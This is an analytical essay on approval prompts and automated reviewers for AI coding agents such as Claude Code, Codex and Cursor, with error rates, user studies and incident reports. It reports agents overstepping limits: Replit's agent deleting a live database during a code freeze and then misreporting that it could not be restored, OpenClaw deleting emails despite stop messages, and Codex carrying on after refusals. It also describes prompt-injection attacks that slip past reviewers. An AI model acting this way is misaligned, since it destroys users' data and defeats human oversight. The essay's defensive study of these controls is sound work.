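The broadest way to avoid permission prompts is bypass mode, in which the agent runs nearly every action without asking. In Claude Code, a user can start it with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and has to accept a warning only the first time. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments, such as a virtual machine without internet access, where the agent can't damage the user's own system. A few prompts still appear in bypass mode, including one for commands that would delete the user's entire home folder. Anthropic has added a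 setting to turn that prompt off as well, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

Anthropic published these shares for June 2026:

| Behavior | Share |
|---|---|
| Had written a shell allow rule by hand | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

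The first share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules like the one for Python. Judging by Anthropic's wording, these are more likely percentages of all active command-line users than of the people who write rules. In that case, almost everyone who writes a rule has one that allows practically anything. Otherwise, about half do.

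The 62% is harder to interpret because it combines people who stopped the prompts only for `npm test`, which is sensible, with people who stopped them all. The 25% of sessions in bypass mode matter most for safety. Some of them presumably ran in isolated environments, as Anthropic recommends, but in the rest nobody had a chance to refuse anything. If people who keep the prompts catch 80% of harmful actions, and harmful actions are equally common in every session, the overall catch rate would be 60%. Any estimate of how well prompts catch harmful actions therefore has to include the people who turned them off, and more people will do so the more often the prompts interrupt them.

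### More experience, fewer prompts

People hand over more control as they get used to the tool. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise with experience. Beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

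This is plausible, but the figures compare accounts with different amounts of use, and people who dislike giving up control may never reach 750 sessions. Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The longest turns are also too long for most people to watch. The top 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

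Interrupting an agent works well for an edit that git can restore, but not for deleting a shared branch, because the deletion takes only a second or two. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that is roughly right, watching and interrupting could be enough for more than 99% of actions, and prompts would be useful only for the rest.

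### What programmers say they do

Salerno and colleagues asked users what they were thinking, which figures on behavior can't show, first in 18 interviews between June and August 2026 and then in the survey. Of the 107 survey respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful and 20.6% said they approve by default. While 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them. Another 31.8% said they check which file the request names, and 25.2% said they concentrate on the command or title.

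One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." Another said they wouldn't read anything if they had three hours left to deliver something. The first account sounds like a learned expectation or habituation, but the second sounds like time pressure, which can make people careless about even the first prompt of the day.

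The answers depended on how the question was worded. When asked about attention in general, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, far more than the share who said they read the requests carefully. The researchers suspect that the 33.6% is too low because people were reporting their own carelessness. They also recruited partly through their own contacts and online forums, which may have attracted people with strong opinions.

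Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access. Most (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. When asked about deleting files, 69.2% were less willing to allow it, and another 23.4% said they never would. More than half (56.1%) said they would never grant full administrator access.

Tools don't always require approval for the actions users would want to approve. Claude Code has a mode called "accept edits", meant for people who would rather review changes afterward. In this mode the agent can also run `rm`, which deletes files, inside the project folder without asking. Someone who chose the mode to avoid prompts about edits may not realize they have also allowed deletions.

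### How auto mode replaces the user's review

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a mode in which an automated reviewer, a second AI model, takes over most of the approvals. Anthropic meant it for people who would otherwise skip the prompts altogether. In the current version, an action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the action run. Broad rules such as `Bash(python:*)` don't count in auto mode, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.
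2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder need no review, since the user can inspect the edits later and undo them with git. Edits to certain protected files do need one.
3. The automated reviewer examines almost everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent learns why and can try something safer.

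The protected files include Claude Code's own settings. Protecting them closes the kind of gap that let a script switch off User Account Control in Windows 7.

Claude Code handles commands that would delete something as important as the home folder separately. By default, in a terminal, it prompts the user and waits two minutes for an answer. If nobody answers, it refuses the command, which protects the user's files but leaves some of the agent's work undone. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further commands of this kind without asking.

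The reviewer works in two stages. In the version Anthropic described in March, the model first answered only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. This stage was fast and used little compute, and most actions passed it. If the answer was to block, the same model reviewed the same material again, this time reasoning before it decided.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these could persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. Claude Code also withholds from the reviewer the web pages and files that the agent has read, because they may contain prompt injections, text planted to make an AI model follow an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent if it finds something suspicious.

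Anthropic tried other combinations. Adding the explanations and the material made the reviewer worse at spotting overreach. When the reviewer saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The combination Anthropic chose has a drawback too. If the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

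The reviewer treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete `login-redesign` from the shared server, so the reviewer should block the command. The user can then permit it by naming both the deletion and the branch, but general permission to delete things isn't enough.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will enforce them. But the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the message that set a limit is lost, the reviewer stops enforcing it, so a user who wants a permanent limit has to use a deny rule.

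When an action is blocked, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer route and not to work around the refusal. The two can be hard to tell apart. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The agent can't tell from a refusal alone whether the user objects to one command or to the whole idea. The researchers recommend letting users specify which.

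If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary prompts again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. In March, Claude Code ended the run if no user was present to answer prompts, but now the agent continues without the blocked action.

### The March error rates

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

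| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this because a reviewer that blocked one in 12 harmless actions would be a nuisance.

Most blocks are probably still false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistaken. That is about as bad as the bedside monitors in San Francisco, but a nurse has to walk to the bed, whereas a blocked agent usually tries another way without interrupting the user.

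The 17% figure is rough because it represents about nine of only 52 cases, so the true rate could reasonably lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterward, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may be easier or harder to detect.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project). The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, and the reviewer treated the user's request as permission. A tired person makes a different mistake, approving a command without noticing what it does. But a programmer who does read the command knows what they meant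 by "clean up", whereas the reviewer has to infer it.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The number of people who review that carefully is unknown and can't be determined from a 97% approval rate.

### The new default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. One reason it gave was the test in which the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch.

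Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or their organization has chosen otherwise. Organizations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. Unattended runs also start in Manual mode, and in them Claude Code refuses anything that needs approval unless the user has arranged for it in advance. The reviewer now normally runs on a newer model than in March, so the March error rates may no longer hold.

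*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. The article comes from Anthropic and profiles satisfied customers, but even they don't use auto mode for everything. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. Another, at the self-driving company Nuro, switches back to manual approval when the agent comments on colleagues' code. People who see few prompts may be more patient with the ones they choose to keep.

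### Codex, Cursor and Copilot

Other coding tools have arrived at similar modes, although they don't all start in the same one.

| | Starting mode | Automated reviewer | Mode without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode | On by default | Bypass permissions |
| Codex | Ask for approval | Optional | Full access |
| Cursor | Auto-review | On by default | Run Everything |

By default, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but needs approval to use the network or edit anything elsewhere. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends this mode only for folders under version control, where the user can restore earlier versions. For other folders, Codex suggests a read-only mode. This is a simple reversibility-based gate that depends on whether the folder is under version control rather than on an assessment of each action.

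OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the optional reviewer changes who answers Codex's approval requests, but not the sandbox or its limits. Of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way forward in four of those seven and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, immediately runs any command on the user's list of allowed commands, according to its *Auto-review Run Mode*. Other commands run in a sandbox if they can, and an AI model reviews the rest. Cursor reports that this model blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Users who prefer fixed rules can choose a mode that uses the list without the AI reviewer. Cursor describes both the list and the reviewer as best-effort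 guardrails, not hard security boundaries, according to *Cursor Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to the product's documentation.

According to Salerno and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot lets users approve an action once, or for a session or longer. GitHub's coding agent can save its work to its own branch on the server but can't push directly to the project's main branch. This keeps its mistakes out of the code everyone else depends on, even if nobody was paying attention to a prompt.

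An approval prompt can also change a user's mode without clear consent. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user objected that the prompt contained a box labeled "Enable Auto-review" that was already ticked. Anyone who clicked "Run" to approve a single command without unticking the box also changed the mode for all their later work. A reply conceded that this wasn't clear enough on consent. Claude Code's prompts for shell commands can offer the same switch, but users have to select it as a separate answer. The cookie experiments suggest that this difference matters, since most people who responded left the boxes as the website had set them.

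## How many dangerous commands reviewers catch

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study that directly measured how many dangerous commands people refuse. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode's automated reviewer on the same commands.

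Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only the tester or only the reviewer stopped. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| All commands | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer caught 89%. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The reviewer caught 800 that the testers missed, and the testers caught six that the reviewer missed. To catch those six, a person would have to answer a prompt about every action the reviewer allows, which is nearly every action.

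A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses, but the commands that the model reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a routine one, so at least some of them were reading the prompts.

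### How much of the failure is fatigue

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but this decline explains few of the misses. If they had kept up the early rate throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. By this estimate, the decline accounts for 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Even after 50 prompts, most of the misses would have happened at the early rate too, since testers would still have missed 83 of every 100 dangerous commands instead of 95.

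The estimate could be too low. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts count as early, and if the early group had already answered 10 or 20, much of the habituation may have happened by then. Some testers had probably used coding agents before and already had the habit of approving.

The estimate could also be too high. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, and the article doesn't specify whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, which at least suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognize.

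The students in the phone experiment started with a catch rate of 87%, but they knew which permissions to refuse. Nobody had told Anthropic's testers to look for anything, which probably explains more of the testers' low starting rate than anything that happened during the session.

### Testers with little to lose

The testers had little reason to protect the project, because it belonged to the study. Someone who assumes a test environment is disposable may approve a deletion they would refuse on their own machine. Laboratory studies of certificate warnings had the same problem. Refusing a prompt could also have slowed the coding work the testers thought they were there to do.

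On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and a programmer working on a real project may be under more time pressure than a paid tester. The testers' ability to read shell commands also matters. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls them developers.

For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands Claude Code's users catch. The finding that the automated reviewer catches more than people do is more reliable, because real users would have to catch six and a half times as many as the testers did to match the reviewer.

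But the 89% applies only to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which made the user's goal clear but left unclear, for example, how much the agent was allowed to change. The reviewer missed far more than the 17% of real overreach that Anthropic had reported in March, especially because some harmful changes were file edits, which it doesn't examine. The person who gave the instruction might do better on such cases, but the experiment didn't test that.

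Apollo Research, an AI safety company, has since inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the ones the reviewer missed to improve it. Across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also had another company, Trajectory Labs, try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works.

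Willison accepts that constant confirmation requests don't make people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second package before the tests, supposedly to download some files, and the second package steals the user's data. A person who saw the command would be unlikely to spot the danger either.

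### Harm in real sessions

To see whether the result held outside the experiment, Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Scores of 7 or higher counted as serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

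These are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing them could mislead if the software flagged sessions in the two modes at different rates. Suppose each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions in every 100,000, and the software caught all of them. If it flagged 381 of every 100,000 sessions with manual approval and 1,000 of every 100,000 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if auto mode's longer stretches of work contained more harmless actions that looked suspicious.

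The users also differed. Auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If people followed this advice, the agent would have had access to a live database more often when they approved commands by hand. This can't easily explain the whole difference, because Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested, including for harm unrelated to live systems.

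Allow rules could also have contributed. Broad ones let practically any command run without a prompt, but auto mode doesn't apply them. So in some sessions with manual approval, the person may never have seen the harmful action. That would still be a reason to prefer auto mode, but it wouldn't show that people overlook information in a prompt.

Longer sessions could bias the comparison in the other direction, because they give an agent more chances to do harm. To settle this, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random and count the harm across all sessions, flagged or not.

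### When people know they should look

People catch many more dangerous commands when finding them is the task. In a browser game by Alex Wauters, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzes about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 rounds. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them.

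Many players caught threats partly by refusing too much. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which only deletes files the project can rebuild, 45% of the time. Seven percent of players approved every command.

Players missed far more dangerous commands when the danger was less obvious. They missed 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of those that tried to access things like stored passwords and keys. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time. This command runs the script that the project has stored under the name "analyze". Here the script included sending data to an outside address, and the game showed the script in the log just above the prompt. Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" commands should therefore have been among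 the easier ones to catch, which makes a rate of 13.6% look worse.

Wauters also found that players missed fewer threats after the first few commands and then more toward the end. The late increase may be due to fatigue, but players were also running out of time and may have rushed to score a few more points.

In Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the danger often lay in earlier steps. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four prompts:

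| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

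People who saw the ordinary short prompt approved more than half of the harmful requests, even though twelve decisions in about 20 minutes are unlikely to tire anyone much. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out a request's effect brought a further gain, but that gain could be due to chance. It disappeared for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the two fullest prompts.

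The extra information takes time to read. At 38.6 seconds each, 50 prompts would take a programmer 32 minutes. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers also had constant reminders to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. The mammogram study suggests that people would also miss a larger share of rare violations even when looking carefully. So the catch rates of the volunteers and those from the game are probably close to the best that each kind of prompt can achieve.

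### Seven months of code reviews

None of these experiments followed participants for more than one session, but records of code review cover longer periods. Before a project accepts a pull request, a reviewer usually reads the proposed changes and then approves them, asks for revisions or only comments.

Code reviews are only indirect evidence about permission prompts, because people who are careful with code aren't necessarily careful with commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without looking closely, such as running a destructive command or reading secret files. Among the others, 67% do, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

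Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests written by agents, using 11,429 reviews from public projects over seven months of 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
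| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comments fell by 22%. Comparing halves instead of tenths gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. The pull requests stayed about the same size, so smaller changes don't explain the rise in approvals.

Yu and colleagues also looked at reviews of human-written code in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of humans'. By June, they approved agents' pull requests about 10 percentage points more often than humans', though they hadn't become more lenient in general.

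### Habituation, workload or justified trust

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews (habituation), had too much to review, or learned from experience that the agents' code was good. They favor habituation combined with a growing workload. They think reviewers who had simply learned to trust the code would have approved more of it but inspected it as thoroughly as before. Instead, comments became fewer and shorter. The reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to be those whose comments declined.

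This argument uses comments to measure inspection, but they are a poor measure of it. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has nothing to comment on, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Some comments aren't about inspection. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Reviewers may have needed to give fewer commands as the agents improved.

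The comparison with human-written code isn't clear evidence for habituation either. Habituation spreads to similar stimuli, and pull requests look much alike whoever wrote them, so if reviewers had habituated, approvals of people's code should have risen somewhat too, but they fell. However, reviewers can usually see which pull requests come from an agent, and may have learned to approve agents' code, but not people's, without checking it carefully.

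The best evidence on workload comes from a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the project) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

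Reviewers seem to have a fixed amount of time for careful review and to approve the remaining pull requests without it. Habituation alone doesn't explain why the number of commented reviews stayed level. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, partly because the company turned to automated reviews.

Reviewers are also commenting less on code that shows no sign of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level for code with evidence of AI use and to 46% for code without it, while regular contributors were typically submitting nearly three times as much code. A general shortage of time would explain both declines, though some of the code with no sign of AI use was probably AI-written too.

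Yu and colleagues also found that the median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits the workload explanation. Most of that time is presumably waiting, which suggests a backlog. But a backlog should make reviewers less careful with everyone's code, so it doesn't explain why approvals of human-written code fell.

Justified trust is the simplest explanation for that difference, if the agents' code really improved. Some evidence suggests it did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests led to later bugs less often in the third quarter studied than in the second, and generally no more often than people's. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of merged changes that developers had to undo didn't rise. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's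 hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

But reviewers don't seem to have matched their trust closely to each agent's record. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) checked 26,283 merged pull requests and found that projects later undid Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and those of another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often. In the study by Yu and colleagues, approval among people who reviewed more than one agent rose by 9.4 percentage points for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. The comparison is rough, because an agent can improve a lot and still have a worse record than another.

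### What a measure of quality would add

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, and that rising approval would be reasonable if the code had improved. If 14% of pull requests had serious flaws at the beginning and reviewers caught 80% of those, they would have asked for changes in 11.2% of reviews, which matches the actual early figure. The later figure of 5.6% could mean that the share of flawed pull requests had halved to 7% and reviewers were as careful as before, or that the share had stayed at 14% and reviewers now caught only 40%. In the second case, reviewers would be letting through three times as many flawed pull requests as at the beginning.

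Later reverts (decisions to undo a merged change) can't fully settle which is true, because a team may not have noticed a flaw yet or may have fixed it without undoing the original change. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, from the same collection of pull requests that Yu and colleagues used, and concluded that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of good code.

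Researchers could measure the catch rate directly by planting flaws. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found the defect when it made a test fail, but when there was no sign of a problem, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed it, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Repeating this with the same reviewers over several months, using equally hard-to-find flaws, would show whether their attention had declined.

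Such a study might find that people pay less attention when they trust the AI more. In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person described checking the AI's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." That may be reasonable for code that a team can still test and revert, but a programmer who trusts the agent's commands in the same way may be unable to undo a mistake.

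## Where approval gates for irreversible actions fail

Public reports of damage done by agents give some idea of how often human approval was the weak point. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 such reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, in which users report faults to a tool's developers. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

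In 158 reports, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing any harm from it. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its output. A report could have several causes:

| Source of the problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action, didn't follow the user's instructions or followed an attacker's | 168 |
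| The agent software's protections failed or didn't suit the task | 218 |
| The user's review didn't stop the action | 105 |

The last row includes the 80 reports in which the user had turned the prompts off and the 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. Six reports are in both groups. In the other 185 reports, or 64%, the researchers didn't count user review as a cause.

Neither group includes users who approved a clear prompt without reading it, so the study can't show how common that is. People may also be reluctant to publish such a mistake, and they tend to file GitHub issues about problems that a developer can fix. The researchers attribute the 80 cases to fatigue because users who kept prompts on would have had to answer hundreds of them per session. That is plausible, but some users had other reasons. One turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate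 files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### Three deletions

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. The project was under a code freeze, so nobody was supposed to change the live system, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. It deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). Apparently both rules relied on the agent's compliance, and there was no approval gate to block the deletion.

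The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself. An agent that is wrong about this after a deletion could also be wrong beforehand, so any gate that relies on the agent to decide which actions are reversible could fail. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction.

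In February 2026, an agent also deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, which Willison quotes, this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and the condensed version left out her instruction. She sent three messages telling it to stop, but it kept deleting until she ran to her computer.

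In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) takes the incident as a sign that a plain-language instruction isn't necessarily enforced. Yue's experience wasn't unusual. In 28 of the 290 reports, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory, and in 38 the agent ignored one.

In the third case, a person did have the chance to refuse. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) is a first-person account by Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He manages it with Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems and records what it has built in a "state file". He had left this file on his old computer, so when Claude Code ran Terraform on the new one, Terraform started building everything a second time. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and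 told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

Grigorev then copied the old state file over so that the agent could compare the two sets. He didn't notice that the agent had replaced the current state file with the old one. When the agent said it would run `terraform destroy`, he let it go ahead, which seemed logical to him because Terraform had created the duplicates. The command deleted everything listed in the old file, including the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

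A prompt showing only `terraform destroy` wouldn't have helped, because Grigorev knew the command was coming and agreed with it. He needed to see what it would delete. Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for the user to approve, but here it ran with automatic approval. It was about 11 p.m., so he may have been tired, but he attributes the mistake to relying too much on the agent.

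None of the three cases clearly involves careless approval after too many prompts. Lemkin and Yue had no enforced gate, and Grigorev agreed to a command whose effect he had misunderstood. An Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) described something closer to rubber-stamping, saying that people rely on AI so much that they essentially stop reviewing its code.

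Experiments provide better evidence that people approve harmful actions when a gate does prompt them for approval. Yan had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day that included seven cases of overreach. In the group that set standing rules for the agent, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

### What a gate is worth

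Suppose a share p of an agent's actions would do harm, and each harmful action would cause a loss of L. Without a gate, the average loss per action is p × L. With a gate, the reviewer catches a share c of the harmful actions, leaving a loss of p × (1 − c) × L. The reviewer also refuses a share f of the harmless actions, each of which costs B in work not done, and every request costs k in time and interruption. The value of asking is the loss without the gate minus all the costs with it:

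V = p × c × L − (1 − p) × f × B − k

In the earlier example of deleting old branches, one deletion in 100 causes a loss of 50, and refusing a harmless one gives up a gain of 1. If the reviewer is always right, the gate is worth 0.50 before subtracting the cost of asking, k. This is the quasi-option value from that example. The table shows the gate's value with other reviewers, also before subtracting k. It assumes that Anthropic's paid testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general.

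| Reviewer | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Value if the loss is 50 | Value if the loss is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Fairly careful | 80% | 2% | 0.38 | 3.98 |
| Paid testers | 13.6% | 3% | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | −0.49 | 4.01 |

If a reviewer approves everything, c and f are both zero, and the formula reduces to V = −k. The loss L no longer affects the result, so the gate adds only delay, whether the action is a small edit or the deletion of the only copy of a database. The common argument that asking matters more when the damage is worse and more permanent therefore holds only if the reviewer would sometimes refuse.

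If the possible loss is very large, forbidding the action can be better than asking about it. With a loss of 500, refusing everything does slightly better than even the fairly careful reviewer, and it takes none of the reviewer's time. Actions that are ruinous and rarely needed may therefore be better blocked by a deny rule that a person has to lift deliberately.

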